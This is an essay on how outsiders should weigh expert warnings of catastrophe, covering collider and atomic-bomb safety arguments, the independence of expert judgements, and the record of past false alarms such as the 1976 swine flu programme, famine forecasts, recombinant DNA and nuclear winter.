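Ord and colleagues praised this structure because a disaster would require several arguments to fail together. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But if they all relied on one assumption that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, that chance would be at least 1 in 1,000.

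They still didn't think the report settled the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument. A defender of the LHC might answer that disaster required extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that didn't evaporate and black holes that stayed neutral. If each of these had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 0.1%, just under the limit. But those chances would be guesses, and raising one of them to 1 in 5 would put the result over the limit.

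Johnson suspects that the physicists chose the answer first and then looked for arguments. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, and one of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Such motives are a reason to discount the physicists' confidence, but critics could check each stage of the argument, and later researchers could build on it. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, worked through the black hole question again for the higher energy instead of assuming that the old answer still applied.

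### The fear of setting fire to the air

Calculation did more to remove an earlier fear. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to consult Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project. Hans Bethe then estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required.

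A fusion fire could spread through the air only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. In a 1946 report, written the year after the first test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the loss was always greater. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated this partly from the size of the nuclei. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured it with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

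Sources differ on how certain the physicists were before the first test, in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke write that without measurements nobody could call ignition impossible. Bethe, in the interview Horgan published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, insisted it had been "absolutely clear" beforehand that ignition would not happen. He said Compton kept worrying because he hadn't seen the calculations.

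In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With more than 2 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million would have meant over 6,000 expected deaths. But Kent could find no basis for the figure in the 1946 report, and Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts how Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in a new warning in 1975, long after physicists had answered the concern, and how Bethe rebutted it again.

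Whether the atmosphere could ignite was an easier question to settle than whether strangelets were dangerous, because the feared fire involved ordinary nuclei and well-understood forces. Researchers could also measure the key reaction in a laboratory without risking a large-scale reaction. Dar and colleagues admitted that strange matter was hypothetical and incompletely understood, so someone could always invent a property that would defeat their argument. Even the 1946 report mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way and recommended further work. Castle Bravo later showed that bomb designers could still overlook an important reaction. But by then the Oak Ridge measurements had given physicists a reason, independent of the designers' yield predictions, to think the atmosphere was safe.

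### What caution costs

Precautions can also lead to deaths. A ban on research may delay a treatment, and the deaths of people waiting for it matter as much as deaths from an accident. Kent accepts that ignoring the benefits of research would make people too cautious. Collider research might contribute to a discovery that saved many lives, and even a very small chance of that could outweigh a one in a million billion chance of disaster. He replies that benefits can justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible, and that Brookhaven had claimed the risk was negligible.

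This argument answers Brookhaven's claim but doesn't justify caution in general. Suppose a line of medical research would save 10,000 lives but has a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people, which is 8,000 expected deaths. Weighing expected deaths against lives saved favors going ahead, and anyone who considered only the catastrophe would wrongly reject the research. The formula for flawed arguments also applies to precautions, since a confident claim that a ban will do little harm can also be wrong. Historical evidence is needed to determine how often real precautions have turned out to be needless.

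A low standard of evidence may also let through more warnings than anyone can handle. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, a NASA manager asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April. A safety rule that never allowed a launch would be useless. Kent calls it premature to worry about this until someone identifies activities that a stricter policy would wrongly stop. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They answer that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the risks cancel out.

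The pencil reply rules out warnings that have no mechanism, but not the many that describe a possible mechanism and are still probably wrong. The comparison with emergency rooms also supports Price less than it seems to. Doctors can admit many healthy patients because tests soon show who can go home. If a concern about an untestable hazard is easy to raise but can be dismissed only with near certainty, unresolved concerns will pile up and compete for the same money and attention. Price's low bar is therefore easier to defend for a first, inexpensive look than for costly restrictions, and those who keep a concern open should say what evidence would close it.

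The hardest objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could dominate every decision. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the victim's wallet. Kent's own figures show how this can happen. He counted everyone who might live during the Earth's remaining billion years and estimated that its destruction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives. A 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of that loss is then as bad as ten certain deaths. An expensive precaution might be justified against a 1 in 10¹⁶ risk and almost certainly wouldn't be against a 1 in 10²⁰ risk, but nobody can tell which of the two they face.

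Some people involved in collider policy proposed accepting any artificial risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is roughly one in a billion per year. This cut-off would stop minute probabilities from dominating decisions. Kent objects that an existing natural risk doesn't justify adding an artificial one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

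Price replies that the Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that worried experts give are far from tiny. He adds that decisions about risk have always had to rely on rough and disputed estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are reasonable, but the first relies on the experts' figures. If those figures mostly reflect who chose to enter the field, or a few people's influence on everyone else, the true probability could be small enough for the objection to apply. Outsiders can take precautions that require little sacrifice without settling this, but for more demanding ones they still have to decide how much weight to give the experts' concern.

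## How many independent judgements a worried group contains

In the earlier example, one worried specialist raises the probability that a hazard is real from 2% to 5.8%. But outsiders usually hear about many experts at once, such as when a hundred scientists sign a warning or most of a field is reported to be worried. People who favour deference tend to think a hundred worried experts must count for far more than one. Sceptics reply that the hundred may have taken the idea from three or four colleagues, so outsiders are hearing the same few judgements repeated. Which side is right about a particular group depends on how its members came to agree.

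### What a hundred separate judgements would show

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician whose 1785 essay contains the idea but does not state it explicitly. Lahno (2014) summarises the theorem in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*. Suppose the members of a group answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of a group of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

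Judges' verdicts are independent if someone who already knew whether the hazard was real could predict one verdict no better after learning another. Independent judges may still agree often, because they are all responding to the same facts.

In that case, an outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios. Each specialist's worry has a ratio of 3, so five worried specialists give a combined ratio of 243, which raises a 2% prior to 83%. Ten raise the same prior to 99.9%. A hundred give a combined ratio of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which makes the odds that the hazard is real roughly 10⁴⁶ to 1, an absurd degree of confidence about something nobody has tested.

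Divided groups give equally strange results. An unworried specialist has a ratio of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%). If 35 of the hundred were worried, the same method would put the probability that the risk is real at about 1 in 36,000. If 45 were worried, it would give 99.9%. Ten people changing their minds could therefore move the estimate from almost zero to almost certain. The multiplication is correct, so the mistake must be in treating the hundred judgements as independent.

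Lahno adds that a majority can mislead even when its members are independent and equally competent. The jury theorem assumes that an expert's "yes" is as trustworthy as the same expert's "no", which is false for rare hazards. In the example, a specialist who isn't worried is right 99% of the time, and one who is worried is right less than 6% of the time. If two out of three independent specialists are worried, the combined ratio is 4.5 and the probability that the hazard is real is 8.4%, so the majority is probably wrong.

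### Followers who add nothing, and some who add something

Goldman doubts that outsiders should simply count the experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

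Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio for two people into two parts:

ratio for both = ratio for the leader × P(follower joins if the hazard is real) ÷ P(follower joins if it is unreal)

The last two terms are the chances that the follower agrees once the leader is worried. For a blind follower, both are 100%, so the ratio stays at 3. It also stays at 3 if the follower copies the leader only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not the risk is real. The follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

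Coady (2006) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. According to Alves and Posselt's account of the exchange in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady's main point is that choosing whom to follow can take skill. If people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast are good judges of meteorologists, their agreement is evidence that the forecaster deserves trust, even if they are bad meteorologists themselves.

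Suppose an outsider thinks a leader is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent leaders worry about 60% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones, while incompetent leaders worry about 40% of both. The outsider should then expect the leader to worry 1.67 times as often about real hazards as about unreal ones. A follower who knows nothing about the hazard repeats 90% of competent leaders' worries and 30% of incompetent leaders' worries. The leader and follower will both worry 2.2 times as often about real hazards as about unreal ones.

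Coady's follower is useful, but this example also meets Goldman's condition. The follower joins a worried leader 66% of the time when the hazard is real and 50% of the time when it isn't, because competent leaders are more often right. How much the followers in a given field add therefore depends on how they choose their leader. If ten people all chose the same leader because of one prize, the last nine add no evidence beyond the first.

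Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which can occur when people decide one after another and can see earlier decisions. Once the first few agree, later people may reasonably set aside their own weaker evidence and go along, so outsiders can learn very little from how many people agree.

A follower can also judge the argument instead of the person making it. Goldman accepts that people add evidence if they hear a leader's reasons, look for objections the leader missed, and agree only when those objections fail. In the table, the leader is already worried and has a ratio of 3, and any worry about a hazard that isn't real rests on a mistake that a check might find.

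| How the second specialist decides | Joins the leader if the hazard is real | Joins if it is unreal | Ratio for both | A 2% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 3 | 5.8% |
| Copies four times in five, at random | 80% | 80% | 3 | 5.8% |
| Checks the argument and catches half of mistakes | 100% | 50% | 6 | 10.9% |
| Studies the hazard separately | 60% | 20% | 9 | 15.5% |
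| Checks the argument and catches nine in ten mistakes | 100% | 10% | 30 | 38% |

The best checker adds more evidence than the specialist who works alone, even though the checker starts from the leader's argument. Influence between experts is harmless, and can even help, if the person influenced would have rejected a bad argument. But checking the algebra won't reveal a false assumption about nature, and if the hazard is hard to test, there may be no check that would. A third person who repeats the second person's check adds no evidence.

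### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

Outsiders usually can't trace which experts influenced which, but Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a test that doesn't require them to. If an outsider could have been certain, before hearing either verdict, that a second expert would agree with the first, their shared belief counts as one judgement. The same applies to any number of experts whose agreement was certain in advance.

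In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell the sex of chickens by the bird's strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that none of them ever misapplies. If they all judge a chicken to be male, there is a 90% chance that it is, just as if only one of them had looked. If one person who goes by head movements, an equally reliable method, then judges it to be female, the chance that it is male falls to 50%. The millions were bound to agree because they used the same method, even if they never met or influenced one another.

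Experts who learned from the same few texts are a less extreme case. Barnett describes a class whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly, so the students tend to get the same questions wrong without copying. Suppose 100 specialists share a small set of texts, and each still worries about 60% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones. For half of the real hazards, the texts make the danger so clear that every specialist worries. For a tenth of the unreal ones, the texts mislead every specialist into worrying. In all other cases the specialists judge independently, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to worry.

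If all 100 readers are worried, the ratio is therefore 50% divided by 10%, or 5. This raises a 2% prior to 9.3%, compared with 5.8% for a single worried reader. Two worried readers would already give a ratio of 4.7, so the other 98 add almost nothing.

Alves and Posselt report an objection from Jennifer Lackey, who thinks experts who share a source can still count as more than one. If two experts separately read a new book in their field and both accept its claim, a layperson has more reason to believe it than if only one had. The example of the shared texts supports her, since a second reader raises the ratio from 3 to 4.7, but it also shows how quickly the gain can run out.

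A formula in Weatherson (2021), *Mixing Expert Opinion*, shows how much the overlap in experts' evidence matters. Suppose two specialists and an outsider all began at 2%, and each specialist has since moved to 10%. The outsider should move to 38% if the specialists found entirely separate evidence, but only to 10% if they saw the same evidence. Weatherson thinks entirely separate evidence must be rare, because experts usually share training that other people lack. Lacking that training also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the experts' evidence overlaps.

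### Why quarrels elsewhere can help

Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement within a field can be a reason to trust its experts where they do agree, though critics often treat it as a reason to distrust everything they say. Experts might agree on a claim because each has examined the evidence critically, or because they all follow a leader. If they all follow a leader, it is hard to see why they disagree on other questions in the same field.

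Suppose an outsider thinks a field is equally likely to be critical or conformist. A critical field agrees that a hazard is worrying in 50% of cases where it is real and 5% of cases where it isn't, while a conformist field agrees in 30% of cases whether or not the hazard is real. Agreement is then about 2.3 times as likely if the hazard is real as if it isn't. If the outsider learns that the field's members argue about several related questions, which is three times as common in critical fields, that ratio rises to 4.

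Experts who hide their disagreements may therefore be making a mistake. Dellsén gives the example of a panel of geneticists that advised the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation in 1956. The panel published an agreed position on how many mutations different doses would probably cause. It did not disclose how much its members disagreed about the uncertainty and the method of calculation, apparently because it feared losing authority. By Dellsén's reasoning, readers who knew of those disputes would have had more reason to trust the agreed position.

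Dellsén says other information can outweigh or cancel this support, and that the disputes must be in the same field. Physicists' disagreements about God don't make physics more credible. The argument is also weaker for a field that exists to study one catastrophe. Its members may disagree fiercely about how and when the catastrophe would happen, yet all agree that it is a serious danger because people who thought otherwise never joined or have left. Dellsén thinks explanations that treat one question as a special case are less simple, but this one is plausible where people usually join because they are concerned.

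### The effective number

For numerical estimates, statisticians can calculate a dependent group's effective number of judgements, which is the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each additional dependent source can fall quickly, and that even a very large group can contribute only a limited amount of information.

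Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0.2, a fifth of the variance (the average squared error) can be thought of as coming from something they all share, such as a mistake in a textbook. The other four fifths come from each expert's own slips. Averaging 100 estimates reduces the part due to individual slips to a hundredth of its size but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average therefore has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/100, or 0.208 of one expert's. It would take 1/0.208, or about 4.8, independent experts to do as well. The general formula is

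effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, no group can be worth more than five independent experts. Adding another hundred experts to the first hundred would raise the effective number only from 4.8 to 4.9, but halving the correlation among the first hundred would raise it to 9.2. Someone who wants a better estimate should therefore look for people who are likely to make different mistakes.

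The formula applies to averages of estimates and is only a rough guide to combining likelihood ratios. Raising 3 to the power of 4.8 gives a ratio of nearly 200, which would raise a 2% prior to 80%. But if the numbers in the shared-texts example were changed so that any two readers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.2, worry by all 100 would have a ratio of just under 5 and would raise the prior only to 9%. All 100 readers almost never agree unless the texts have swayed everyone, so their agreement can't be better evidence than the texts are.

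The correlation between experts' errors is also hard to measure, because researchers can't know the errors until they know the truth. For a catastrophe that has never happened, outsiders have to look for indirect signs that the experts reached their judgements independently.

### Signs of independence

One sign that a worried group contains several independent judgements is that its experts come from different disciplines. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that ten identical experts who each think for themselves do little more than check the same evidence ten times. Wright compares three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with a group of one such macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist. The mixed group is less likely to accept a false claim about unemployment, because its members can raise more kinds of objection.

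Agreement between experts with complementary skills can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones. In Barnett's example, two people are each right five times out of six. An answer they agree on has an 83% chance of being right if one always copies the other, 96% if they are independent, and 100% if they never make mistakes on the same questions. A chemist and an ecologist who both worry about a new compound may come close to the last case if each knows most about what the other is likely to get wrong.

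Another sign of independence is that the experts have different reasons for concern. If fifty people all cite one calculation, an outsider should mainly ask whether the calculation is right and how many of the fifty have checked it. The ozone hole was measured both from the ground and by satellite, and a fault in the ground instruments would not have produced the same readings from the satellite.

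Experts' judgements are also more independent if they formed them before they had much contact with one another. Dated papers and private forecasts can show this, but joint statements usually can't. Wright notes that Norwegian and Swedish governments often appoint expert committees whose reports present a consensus, and that members can feel pressure to go along with it. A committee could reduce the problem by having its members write down their views before the first meeting.

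A letter with a hundred signatures is especially hard to interpret, because a few people usually write it and the rest decide whether to sign. The number of people who refused matters as much as the number who signed. A hundred signatures show that most of the scientists accepted the text if the organisers asked 110 of them, but if they asked 5,000, the signers may be the ones who were already worried.

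The last sign of independent judgement is that people have changed their minds in both directions. De Cruz found such changes among philosophers of religion, so at least some of them were not simply following the majority. If every change is towards concern, the cause may be strong evidence or strong social pressure. Outsiders can try to tell which by asking people who became worried what argument or result persuaded them, and by looking for people who stopped worrying and then left the group.

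Members of a group can still judge a risk independently when their concern has a single origin. Researchers who accepted Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments about AI on trust add little evidence beyond those two people's conclusions, but researchers add more if they tried to refute the arguments and failed, or became worried through their own study of AI systems.

### One conclusion, incompatible arguments

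Different reasons for concern are harder to interpret when they can't all be right. Suppose one engineer thinks a dam will collapse because it is too rigid to move with the ground, and another because it is too flexible to hold back the water. A third finds neither fault and thinks the dam is safe. Two of the three engineers expect a collapse, even though most of the group rejects each explanation for it.

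Lahno describes a similar problem in which a committee awards a fellowship only to candidates who have both a good project and excellent publications. Two of its three members approve of a candidate's project and two approve of the publications, but only one approves of both. The candidate wins if the committee votes on each requirement separately and loses if it votes directly on the award.

The engineers' disagreement could make their warning more credible. An outsider who trusts all three equally might give each view a one in three chance of being right. The dam can't be both too rigid and too flexible, so the two chances of collapse add up to two in three. Scientists reason similarly in what Dellsén calls robustness analysis, which gives more credit to a conclusion that follows from many different assumptions. If the ground under the dam moves so much that any design would be either too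 rigid or too flexible, the conclusion holds whichever engineer is right.

On the other reading, the disagreement makes the warning less credible. At least one of the two worried engineers has a bad argument, yet they reached the same conclusion. Perhaps they distrusted the dam from the start, or heard that a respected colleague did, and then each looked for a fault. In that case their arguments had little to do with why they agreed, and an outsider could have predicted that they would agree whether or not the dam was sound.

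An outsider can try to tell the two readings apart by asking each worried engineer what they would conclude if their argument were wrong. If an engineer says the dam would then probably be safe, they were relying on the argument. But an engineer who immediately names a different fault may have been worried before finding either one, unless they had already written about the second.

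## What the record of past warnings shows

Experts who reach their views independently can still all be wrong. Earlier warnings can help show how often this happens, but the argument from past failures needs a base rate, which requires a list of warnings with a verdict on each. The main systematic list comes from a dispute about regulation. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious hazards before science has proved them, often say that it produces needless rules. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count such rules in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

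### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The three researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, and agreed with that description in four. Hansen and Tickner restate the study and list every case with its verdict in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013.

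The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On their scale, "high confidence" starts at 67%. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on published studies. If reviewers disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false.

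| Verdict | Cases | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 13% | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
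| False alarm | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Researchers later found that the mechanism in rats doesn't seem to operate in people. Food irradiation, which kills germs and insects, is the second accepted case of a false alarm. After animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968. They approved no new uses for years. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found that food irradiated at normal doses was safe to eat.

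The other two are the swine flu programme of 1976 and the Department of Agriculture's plan for extra maize planting in 1971. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had devastated the American crop in 1970, and the department expected it to return. It did, but it caused much less damage, probably because of the weather. This is a doubtful example of a false alarm, because a mild season doesn't show that the danger was unreal, just as a safe shuttle flight didn't show that the engineers were wrong.

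### How the sorting affects the result

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but thought the study's criteria labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, he objected to treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the study found so few false alarms.

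Hansen and Tickner's study has no category for real risks that experts overestimated, and acid rain may be one. Critics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner therefore class acid rain as a real risk. To judge the experts' accuracy, one would also need to know whether they had expected much wider damage.

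The original researchers published a reply to Cox in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other people might sort some cases differently. They say they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. This only partly answers Cox. If he is right about a case, it may belong among the uncertain risks. It would still not be a proven false alarm, but the contrast between 28 real risks and four false alarms would be weaker than it looks.

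The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in people. An alarm can therefore stay undecided for decades. If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 47 false alarms out of 88, or 53%, instead of 4.5%. Nobody has shown that they were, but the result depends heavily on how one counts unsettled cases. Some of them do get settled. In 2024, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

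### Why a count of regulations is not a count of warnings

Requiring that a regulator acted is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it excludes many of the cases that matter for judging expert concern. A 1998 study of 12 children suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and in 2004 most of the original authors withdrew the suggestion. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. It would clearly be a false alarm in a count of warnings, although most specialists never shared the worry.

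Not every unregulated alarm was false. One of the 11 concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker went bankrupt because of claims from women the device had injured.

Warnings that led to regulation are also more likely to be right than warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner describe how court challenges, slow procedures and industry pressure discourage agencies from acting on suspicion alone. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 concern real hazards, and regulators act on 15 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80. About 65% of the warnings regulators acted on (15 of 23) are right, compared with 20% of all the warnings. A study of only the warnings that led to regulation would miss 72 of the 80 false alarms.

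The researchers' method of finding cases creates a bias in the other direction. Most cases came from four works, several of them by writers who set out to expose exaggerated scares, and such writers look for the warnings that seem weakest to them. The 88 cases therefore show how well critics' accusations held up. Even if few of those accusations were right, the success rate of warnings in general could be high or low.

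The European Environment Agency's collection has the opposite bias. Its two volumes contain 34 case studies, and the agency's *More or less precaution?* counts only five that describe precautionary action. Most of the others are about hazards, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, on which governments acted late. According to its *Twelve late lessons*, the gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it was often decades and sometimes more than a century. These histories show that experts have been right about dangers that governments neglected, but they can't show how often experts are right, because the editors wanted cases with lessons about delay.

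Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers. Comparing a collection of neglected warnings with a collection of false alarms can't establish this. If experts had issued 200 warnings and 40 had been right, one editor could fill a book with 30 correct warnings that were neglected, and another could fill one with 30 false alarms. Both books would be accurate, but either would mislead its readers about the other 170 warnings.

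### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In March, President Gerald Ford consulted leading flu and public health experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

According to Hansen and Tickner, the outbreak fitted several popular theories. One was that major epidemics came every 11 years, with the next due in 1977, and another was that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. Specialists also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Experts who had all learned these theories were likely to agree, so their unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Many of those present also felt that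 Ford had already decided.

Some evidence suggested that the fear was exaggerated. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the epidemic appeared. The committee never properly discussed this, and the director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long.

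About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Later events refuted the warning, since the feared epidemic never came. Vaccination can't explain its absence, because about 160 million Americans remained unvaccinated and the virus didn't reappear in other countries either.

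Ford's decision to act is easier to defend than the forecast. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million. If vaccination could have prevented all the damage, a 2% chance of another pandemic on that scale would have justified the spending on economic grounds alone. Side effects and lawsuits raised the cost, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false.

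### Famine

The 88 cases include none of the four best-known warnings cited in these arguments. The oldest of the four is the warning of mass famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. A year earlier, William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a former diplomat, had predicted famine by 1975.

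Many biologists and population researchers agreed that rapid population growth was a serious problem, and the US National Academy of Sciences published reports calling for slower growth. The forecast of unavoidable mass starvation had less support. Plant breeders were already testing more productive crops, and the economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations lead farmers to produce more.

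World population doubled from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, but food production grew faster. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted new varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people over the next two decades, but the death toll never approached Ehrlich's figure. War or government policy was often a major cause of these famines. Ehrlich's timetable had clearly failed by the early 1980s, although he and Anne Ehrlich still defended the book's main message in 2009.

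Research and events showed that the danger was smaller than Ehrlich had warned. Fear of hunger was one reason governments and foundations paid for better crops, which averted part of the harm. But his forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no emergency programme would prevent the famines. Acting on the fear of overpopulation also did harm. During a state of emergency in the mid-1970s, Indian officials sterilised more than six million men in about a year, many of them under pressure.

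### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, perhaps including cancer. The letter described the danger as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

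About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do. Most supported letting research resume under strict safety rules. A few prominent biologists objected, including James Watson, who had signed the letter but had come to think the concern was excessive. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it supported.

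The correction came quickly, much of it from other disciplines. Most of those who raised the alarm were molecular biologists, who knew how to move genes but had little experience with epidemics. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain was too weak to become an epidemic germ by accident. Researchers then put the genes of a mouse virus into this strain and exposed mice to it. The results, published in 1979, showed that the altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules around the same time and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

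The fear turned out to be wrong for ordinary gene-splicing with the standard strain. Scientists narrowed it rather than dropping it altogether, and they still use strict containment when they alter dangerous germs. After the rules loosened, laboratories did vastly more of these experiments with less protection, and no epidemic followed. This is unusually good evidence that the stricter rules had not been preventing a disaster.

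The warning from Berg and his colleagues holds up better than Ehrlich's. They claimed only that a risk might exist, asked for time to examine it, and lost some of their own research time by doing so. Their concern led to the experiments that removed most of it. Their warning was not a plain failure of expert judgement, because they were asking for tests rather than making a forecast.

### Nuclear winter

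In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the best-known calculation of the smoke's effects in December 1983. They estimated that smoke from a large war could block so much sunlight that land temperatures in the northern hemisphere would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. In a companion article, Ehrlich and others wrote that they couldn't rule out human extinction.

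Many scientists took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about its size. The US National Research Council called severe cooling a clear possibility in a report that stressed the uncertainties. The 1983 model left out oceans, which store heat, and winds, which mix warm and cold air. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought extinction extremely unlikely.

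In 1991 retreating Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to harm farming across much of Asia. Most of the smoke stayed low, and the serious effects were regional. This counted against his reasoning about how high smoke would rise, although burning cities might send it higher than burning wells did.

The estimates then became more worrying again. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a large war could cool the planet by an average of 7 or 8 °C, and that about half of that cooling would remain after ten years. Sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little smoke would reach that height to cause a nuclear winter.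 In 2022 another group assumed more high-altitude smoke and estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

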